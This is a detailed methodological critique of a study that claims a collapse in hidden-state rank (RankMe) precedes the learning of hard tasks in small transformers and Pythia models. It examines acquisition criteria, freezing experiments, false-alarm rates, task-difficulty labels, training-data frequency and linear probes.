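With the midpoint as the criterion, the precursor rate falls from 100% in the smallest network to 22% in the 85-million-parameter network. That result alone would suggest that precursors disappear in larger networks even on hard tasks, whereas the results for the 90% mark alone would suggest that size makes no difference.

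Billa replies that a network with 0 to 15% accuracy can't yet do the task. Log-probability can indeed rise a long way before the network learns any arithmetic. The networks write their answers using 41 possible characters, and a network that guesses evenly among all of them gives the correct character a log-probability of −3.71. If it learns only that answers consist of digits, this rises to −2.30, which is 38% of the way to a perfect score of 0. Reaching the 25% mark is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned any arithmetic.

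But the 25% column shows that log-probability gives an earlier signal than RankMe. In every case, it had covered a quarter of the distance by the time RankMe reached its lowest point. Neither event shows that the network is about to learn multiplication.

This bears on the Pythia models, where Billa uses a log-probability criterion and attributes the missing precursor gaps to the tasks being easy. Most of the hard tasks in the 85-million-parameter network also show no precursor when the log-probability midpoint is used, so the criterion alone could explain the missing gaps. Billa could tell these explanations apart by applying one accuracy rule to every Pythia task where accuracy can be measured.

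### The layer-freezing experiment

Even if the collapse doesn't predict learning, learning could still depend on it. Billa's only direct test of this is the layer-freezing experiment on the smallest network. The network learned three-digit addition later with the output-side layer frozen and sooner with the input-side layer frozen. But when Billa repeated the experiment with a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed learning. In the revision, Billa concludes that the experiment does not provide reliable causal evidence.

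The unfrozen networks vary too much for one run to show how freezing a layer affects learning. In the freezing experiment, the network with no frozen layers learned three-digit addition at step 19,500, but in the main results, a network of the same size learned it at step 7,500. This 12,000-step difference is almost as large as the 14,000-step delay from freezing the output-side layer, and much larger than the 300 to 3,600 steps that Billa gives as the typical spread between seeds on hard tasks. The network with the input-side layer frozen learned addition at step 11,500, so freezing that layer appears to speed up learning compared with the first unfrozen run but delay it compared with the second.

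Freezing a layer is also an indirect way to test whether the collapse matters, because it stops half the layers of a two-layer network from learning for 1,000 steps, which could delay a task whatever the hidden states do. For example, it delayed copying eight digits from step 800 to step 1,200 or 1,300, depending on which layer was frozen. A more direct test would add a penalty to the loss whenever RankMe falls, which would keep the hidden states spread out while every layer trains. The closest existing evidence suggests that the collapse isn't needed. When Gopalani and Hu gave a network the finished attention pattern from the start, its hidden states collapsed much less and it learned faster.

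### What a useful signal would have to show

A useful signal needs a known false-alarm rate, since any alarm can catch every event if it goes off often enough. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the share of events caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. In its simulated example, an alarm based on variance had a false-alarm rate of 49% when set to catch 90% of transitions.

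In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report this trade-off for a grokking signal. They follow the log-probabilities of 100 correct answers and fit a simple linear model to how their distribution changes over a short window. An alarm goes off when the linear model's error exceeds ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows. They tested it on 5 networks that grokked and 12 that did not.

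The alarm went off in four of the five networks that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, and in six of the 12 that did not. A network that set off the alarm therefore had a 40% chance of grokking, compared with 29% across all 17 networks. A more sensitive threshold caught all five networks that grokked but gave false alarms in 11 of the other 12. On another group of runs, the original rule caught none of the networks that grokked. Wang and colleagues report enough to show how weak this detector is, but Billa's precursor rate doesn't allow the same judgement about RankMe.

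Howe goes further by training some networks that cannot learn the ability in question, induction. Induction needs an attention head that looks at the previous token, and the signal is the appearance of this head. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed, plus 15 controls. Ten of the controls saw text without repetition, so they had no reason to learn induction, and the other five had only one layer, which is too few to learn it.

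The signal appeared in all 30 normal networks before they learned induction, and in none of the controls. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful for another reason. There, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring an early improvement in copying as well as the attention signal removed the false alarms. Even a signal tied to the right mechanism can fail if that mechanism is also useful for something else. The RankMe collapse is not tied to any such mechanism, and if it is as universal as Billa reports, it would appear in every one of these controls.

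The early collapse occurs in all tasks, so only what happens afterwards can provide information about a particular task. The recovery of RankMe differs between tasks, but harder tasks take longer to learn and so leave more time for recovery. In the first version, Billa found a correlation of 0.74 between the amount of recovery and when the task was learned, and attributed it to both depending on difficulty. The speed of recovery did not predict which task a network would learn first.

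Billa also measured how far RankMe on one task differed from its average across tasks, which removes much of the shared collapse. None of the 13 measures in that comparison, including this one, came first in more than 69% of cases at every network size. The test pooled easy and hard tasks, so it is still worth repeating on the hard tasks alone, with controls that never learn them.

Finally, someone has to make the forecast before the outcome is known. In Howe's 30 networks, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the attention signal. Howe used half the networks to set a forecast range of about 300 steps, and the other 15 all learned induction within it. Forecasting the same step for every network would not have worked, because their learning times were too far apart. The training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.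 Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to two sets of new networks with different settings. All 10 forecasts were correct in one set, and 9 of 10 were correct in the other.

These networks are tiny and trained on artificial languages, and the results cover only one ability, whose mechanism researchers already understood. The delay also didn't stay fixed, as Howe could more than double it by changing either the learning rate or the batch size. A rule based on the proportion of training time worked better, and passed a test on five new networks.

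Public language models can't yet provide an equally strong test. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, the attention signal was already present at step 512, when the models could not yet copy repeated sequences, and they could do so by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000. But all five models gained this ability between the same two checkpoints, so the training step alone would have predicted it as well as the signal did.

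A similar test could reuse Billa's architecture and tasks. The simplest forecast is that the 151-million-parameter network will learn each task at the same step as the 85-million one. At the middle level, this forecast is off by 900 steps for addition but by only 100 steps each for modular arithmetic and multiplication. To be useful, a forecast based on RankMe would have to have smaller errors than these on networks that nobody has trained yet.

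## How to tell that a task is hard for a model, and why easy tasks show no precursor

To predict whether a new network will show a precursor, we also need to know beforehand whether the task will be hard for it. Billa judges difficulty afterwards, from the step at which the network learned the task. So the central claim that precursors persist while the task stays hard is partly true by definition.

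### Labels that come from learning times

With T for the acquisition step and C for the collapse step, the precursor gap G is

$$G = T - C.$$

In Billa's small networks, C varies by no more than about 800 steps, while T ranges from 100 to 56,000, so nearly all the variation in G comes from T. If "hard" means that T is large, then hard tasks have gaps because G is T minus C.

The claim has some content because it could be false. The collapse might come much later in larger networks, and then a task learned at step 5,000 would show no gap, however hard it was. But that makes it a claim about when the collapse happens, and calling the task hard adds only that the network learned it late.

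Sorting shows how much the labels "hard" and "easy" depend on when a network learns the task. In the first version, the smallest network learned to sort five numbers at step 9,000, and Billa called sorting hard. In the revision, a network of the same size learned the same task at step 1,100, and Billa called it easy. The first version counted a task as learned at a lower accuracy, 10%, which should have made the recorded step earlier, so the difference must come from something else, such as different training runs.

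Each task keeps one label at every network size, so some labels fit particular networks badly. In the first version, the smallest network took 19,000 steps to learn the parity of eight bits, which Billa describes as behaving like a hard task. Parity kept its easy label because larger networks learned it quickly. The first version separated easy from hard tasks at 1,000 steps. Applying that threshold to each network separately in the revised results, excluding copying, changes 17 combinations of task and network from easy to hard and five from hard to easy.

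The problem is most serious for the Pythia models. Billa counts all seven of the original sets of examples, including simple arithmetic, as easy because the models learned them early. Yet the first version refers to a "known arithmetic phase change" at about step 65,000 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and Billa chose checkpoints from steps 50,000 to 80,000 to cover it. Whether arithmetic was hard for this model therefore depends on the criterion for having learned it. If the model became able to do arithmetic only around step 65,000, the task was hard, and the gap from the early collapse was longer than the 49,000 steps reported for logical deduction. The task was easy if the model learned it early by the log-probability criterion.

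Billa lists the claim as one of three falsifiable predictions and says it needs testing on more than one hard ability. Researchers also need to list the hard tasks before they look at the training run.

### How difficulty changes with network size

Even if we accept learning time as a measure of difficulty, it does not always fall as networks grow. The table gives the training step at which networks learned each of four tasks in the revised experiment.

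| Parameters | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying single digits | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| Hardest modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Sorting eight numbers | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 7,500 | 10,500 | 6,900 | 11,500 | 7,900 | 13,000 |

Testing the claim requires a task that goes from hard to easy as the network grows. Three tasks do this: single-digit multiplication, single-digit addition (from step 2,000 to 800) and the easiest modular arithmetic (from step 3,200 to 900). The last two fall below 1,000 steps only in the largest network, and Billa's precursor rate for that network covers only the middle level of difficulty. The rates therefore omit two of the three cases where one could see a gap close.

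Single-digit multiplication also has only about 100 possible problems. Given how often each task appears in training, the smallest network had seen every problem about 43 times by step 1,600, and the largest about 11 times by step 400. The larger network may just memorize faster, in which case we would learn little from this about tasks that require a general procedure.

The hardest modular arithmetic also gets easier as networks grow, but most of the improvement comes between the two smallest networks. The acquisition step falls by only 6% when the parameter count grows sixfold, from 25 million to 151 million. Learning to sort eight numbers takes about as long at every size.

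One run per network size can't establish that three-digit addition gets harder as networks grow. The largest network takes almost twice as long as the smallest, which suggests that it does, but two runs of the smallest network differ by 12,000 steps, about twice the range of the whole row.

The networks also differ in their learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move in each step. The peak rate is 3×10⁻⁴ for the three smallest networks and 1×10⁻⁴ for the 25-million- and 85-million-parameter networks. A crude correction is to divide the two larger networks' step counts by three. Three-digit addition then takes them the equivalent of about 3,800 and 2,600 steps, fewer than any of the smaller networks, and the apparent increase in difficulty disappears.

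This correction probably goes too far, because a parameter change of a given size tends to affect a wider network's output more, which is one reason to lower the learning rate in wider networks. Still, the correction shows that acquisition steps depend on the training settings as well as task difficulty. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each model size and use several runs.

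### Digits, success rates and final accuracy

The simplest independent measure of difficulty is a property of the task that the experimenter sets before training, such as the number of digits. It works well on some of Billa's tasks. For addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication, all six networks either learned the levels in the intended order or never learned the hardest one. Because the collapse comes so early, the gap also grows from level to level. These results could have contradicted this version of the claim, but they are consistent with it.

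It shows that difficulty set in advance can be used in place of acquisition time, at least within one task. It still doesn't support RankMe as a predictor, because gaps measured from a fixed step would grow in the same way.

On other tasks, numbers with more digits did not take the smallest network longer to learn. It learned to reverse three, five and eight digits at the same step, 700, and it learned to compare three-digit numbers at step 400 but one-digit numbers at step 1,100. The pass mark may explain the comparison result. If the numbers are drawn evenly, always answering "less" scores 45% on one-digit pairs, where ties are common, and about 49.9% on three-digit pairs. On a test of 1,000 examples, the three-digit score can easily come out above 50% by chance.

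The number of digits also can't be used to compare difficulty across different tasks, such as reversing eight digits and adding three-digit numbers. The sparsity of an attention pattern and the length of the input have the same limitation, and tasks are hardest at intermediate sparsity. These properties all stay the same when the network changes, so by themselves they can't show how hard a task is relative to a network's capacity.

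The share of runs from different random starting points that learn a task depends on the network. A task that two of ten runs learn is harder for that model than one that nine of ten learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports these rates for Pythia. They are based on the final checkpoint, so calculating them doesn't require knowing when each run learned the task.

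But ten runs give only a rough estimate. If seven succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 35% to 93%. The measure also can't distinguish between models once all their runs succeed, as happened with copying in the two largest Pythia sizes. The rate still depends partly on how long the runs last, because a run that stops too early counts as a failure.

Final accuracy is easier to measure because it requires only one finished model, but it is least useful where precursor gaps can be measured. A gap exists only if the network learns the task, and judged by final accuracy, nearly every task was easy for Billa's small networks. Where final accuracy is low, as with logical deduction in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the model hasn't learned the task, so there is no gap to measure.

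A researcher could avoid this by taking the difficulty labels from a different model. They could collect questions that a fully trained 160-million-parameter model gets wrong, group them by how badly it does, and then look for precursors on each group in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The labels would not depend on the larger model's training run. They would still tend to predict its learning times, as any good measure of difficulty should, but that prediction could be wrong.

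### How often a task appears in the training data

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) develops the most promising measure of how hard a task is for a model. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere. They use two properties of a task, how often it appears and how complex it is, to explain which tasks a larger model can learn that a smaller one can't. Both properties can be fixed before training begins.

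Their theory covers a simple linear network that learns many regression tasks at once. Each task consists of several features, which are independent directions in the input that help predict the answer. Task k appears with frequency πₖ, and its feature number j has strength λₖⱼ. The utility of a feature is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}.$$

A network of width N can hold N features, and it does best when it keeps the N with the highest utility. A task is complex when its strengths fall off slowly, so it needs many features.

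Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, 0.113 and 0.056, and the rare task's have utilities of 0.1, 0.05 and lower. A network with room for four features learns only those of the common task. With room for five, it also learns the first feature of the rare task.

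Huang and colleagues call the width at which this happens the critical width. For a rare feature r, it is

$$N_r^{\mathrm{crit}} = \min\{N : \mu_N \le \pi_r \lambda_r\},$$

where μ_N is the utility of the common tasks' Nth most useful feature. In the example it is 5. Dividing the critical width by the network's actual width would give a number for difficulty relative to capacity. It would be 1.25 for a network of width 4, which can't learn the feature, and 0.05 for one of width 100, which has plenty of room. The number falls as the network grows and requires no learning times.

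A small network can also fail on a rare task because it forgets. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied a large batch of it, keeping its overall frequency the same. After each batch, the small networks briefly encoded the rare task, then lost it when training on the common tasks overwrote it. The larger networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it with the next batch.

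In the small networks, the early signal of a rare task appears repeatedly, but the network never learns the task. A single checkpoint saved just after a rare batch could therefore give a false alarm.

Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on language models. They trained OLMo models at five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks added. For these tasks, they assigned each of 100 random words a hidden value from 0 to 99. One task was to determine whether the first of two words had the smaller value, and the other was to give the word whose value equaled the sum of the two words' values modulo 100. The frequency of task examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

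Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. The models also learned tasks in order of frequency, which was set before training, so frequency predicted the order of learning in a way that Billa's labels can't. The larger models had high accuracy on the half of the 10,000 word pairs kept out of training, which showed that they had learned the rule. On modular addition, grokking appeared only in larger models that saw the task frequently.

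The models also ended with a higher loss on the task when its examples came in clusters up to 100 batches apart, even though its overall frequency stayed the same. Frequency alone is therefore an incomplete measure of difficulty.

There are other obstacles to using the formula for critical width. It describes which features a linear network should end up with, but doesn't directly give the step at which the network gains them. Huang and colleagues varied only frequency in the language models because, they note, the complexity of a natural task is difficult to define. The frequency of a natural task is also hard to measure, since the same task appears in many wordings. They searched the training text for phrases such as "it has increased from" to get a minimum estimate for two natural tasks. Doing the same for logical deduction would be much harder.

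Frequency can't explain the differences between Billa's tasks either, because every task and level appeared equally often. But an experimenter could easily vary it, for example by making copying so rare that a network learns it only after 10,000 steps. Copying would then be hard in the sense of slow to learn, even though the network would still have to compute the same thing. A gap would almost certainly appear, and it would show that gaps depend on delay and not on complexity.

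Withholding a task from early training would be even more informative. A network could train for its first 5,000 steps without seeing any multiplication, while someone measured RankMe on multiplication problems throughout. If the hidden states for those problems still collapsed at the usual time, the collapse could not be a response to learning multiplication.

"Hard" also covers two different situations that the precursor claim runs together. Huang and colleagues separate abilities that a smaller model would gain with more data from those it would never gain at its size. Their argument starts from a standard formula for a model's loss,

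$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is here the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. More data shrinks the last term but leaves A/N^α untouched, so a large enough model can reach losses that a small one never will. They acknowledge that the formula may not hold with unlimited data. If it does, a precursor gap can exist only for tasks of intermediate difficulty, which are slow to learn but within the model's reach. On tasks beyond its reach, an early collapse is followed by nothing.

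### Missing or undetected

Easy tasks may have no precursor, or they may have one that appears too shortly before the behaviour to be detected. In four combinations of network and level, Billa records the comparison task as learned at step 100, the first checkpoint after the untrained network. Billa could not have detected a precursor in those cases, even if one existed.

RankMe was measured less often than accuracy in some networks, as the following figures show.

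| Parameters | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints with RankMe | 206 | 206 | 76 | 126 | 126 |
| Easy tasks with a precursor, out of five | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The precursors on easy tasks vanish at the same model size where Billa began to measure RankMe at fewer checkpoints. According to Billa, coarser sampling can shift the estimated low point of RankMe by a few hundred steps. That shift matters a lot for a task learned as early as copying but hardly at all for one learned at step 5,000, and the rate of precursors on hard tasks didn't change.

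This may be a coincidence. The larger networks also learn most easy tasks sooner, which would shorten the gap however often RankMe was measured. And if the missing checkpoints are all from late in training, they don't affect the easy tasks. But the two explanations have not been separated. This matters because the disappearance of precursors in larger networks is half of the claim.

Pythia's early checkpoints have a similar limitation because the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next. If RankMe is lowest at the checkpoint for step 128, the true low point could be anywhere between steps 64 and 256. An ability that the model gained at step 200 might have come before or after the low point.

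The obvious test is to measure RankMe and accuracy after every step for the first 1,000 steps. At about one second per measurement, this would take roughly 17 minutes per task in the smallest network. If RankMe repeatedly reached its low point 30 steps before copying across runs, the precursor would exist, and the saved checkpoints would have been too far apart to show it. If accuracy passed 50% while RankMe was still falling, there would be no precursor by Billa's definition, however often checkpoints were saved.

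The second result seems more likely for copying, which the networks appear to learn during the collapse. Even then, the answer would depend on which point in the collapse one picks. One of Billa's measures in the first version was the step at which RankMe first drops below half its starting value. This comes before the lowest point, so an easy task could have a precursor by one marker but not the other. When the internal change and the improvement in behaviour each last hundreds of steps and overlap, there may be no single answer to which came first.

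Sorting eight numbers would be a useful addition to the test. All six networks learned it between steps 1,500 and 1,800, soon after the collapse. If the claim is right, sorting should show a gap of several hundred steps at every model size, even though it is labeled easy.

### What linear probes find on easy tasks

In the smallest network, one of Billa's linear probes could read the answers to copying, the easiest kind of task, from the hidden states with a score of 0.81 when the network's own accuracy was 0.00. This looks like a precursor. If it is one, easy tasks only appear to lack precursors because RankMe doesn't detect them.

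However, the probe is scored on each token (here, one digit), while the network is scored on the whole answer. If the probe gets each of five digits right with probability 0.81, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability 0.81⁵, or about 0.35. The fair figure to compare with the network's 0.00 is therefore closer to 0.35 than to 0.81.

Errors may not be independent, but that can't explain the whole difference. If 0.81 is the average over the five digits, the average error rate per digit is 19%. Even if no answer contained more than one error, at most 95% of answers would be wrong, so at least 5% would be fully correct. The network got none right, so the probe found information that the network wasn't using.

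Training may not have put the information there. The answer to a copying problem is already in the input, and a network with random parameters passes some of its input through to its hidden states. A probe might find the digits before training starts, so we need to compare a high probe score on copying with the score at step 0 to tell whether training changed anything.

A linear probe is trained on its own examples. The network's output layer also reads the last hidden states linearly, so if a probe on those states succeeds where the network fails, the network may lack only suitable output weights. On an easy task, it could learn those weights within a few hundred steps. The probe would then succeed before the network does, but only because its weights were trained separately.

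Huang and colleagues use a stricter method on their OLMo models. They look for a part of the hidden states that, when altered, changes the model's answers, which shows that the model uses the information there. For the comparison task, this part is a single direction along which the 100 words line up in order of their hidden values. They then measured how well each model represented this order during training. Larger models and models that saw the task more often learned the order faster. Accuracy on new word pairs was high when the order was strongly represented.

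They found the direction in models that had already learned the task, so it could not have served as a warning in the first such model, though it might in later models if the same kind of structure always appears. They compare features with accuracy but do not establish which comes first. Since they control the frequency of the task, the same setup could show whether the order of the words appears before the correct answers, and whether the gap between them grows as the task becomes rarer.

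For Billa's networks, a fair test would score both the probe and the network digit by digit, and subtract the probe's score on the untrained network. It should also track the log-probability of the correct answer, which improves much earlier than accuracy. If the usual ratio between their timings holds for copying in the smallest network, log-probability would pass its midpoint somewhere between steps 50 and 230. If the probe improved even before log-probability did, easy tasks would have a precursor after all, and its apparent absence in larger models would be a limitation of RankMe. Probing takes far more computing time, though. It took about 146 of the 231 hours in the revised study, compared with about 7 for testing the five smaller networks' answers and measuring their RankMe.
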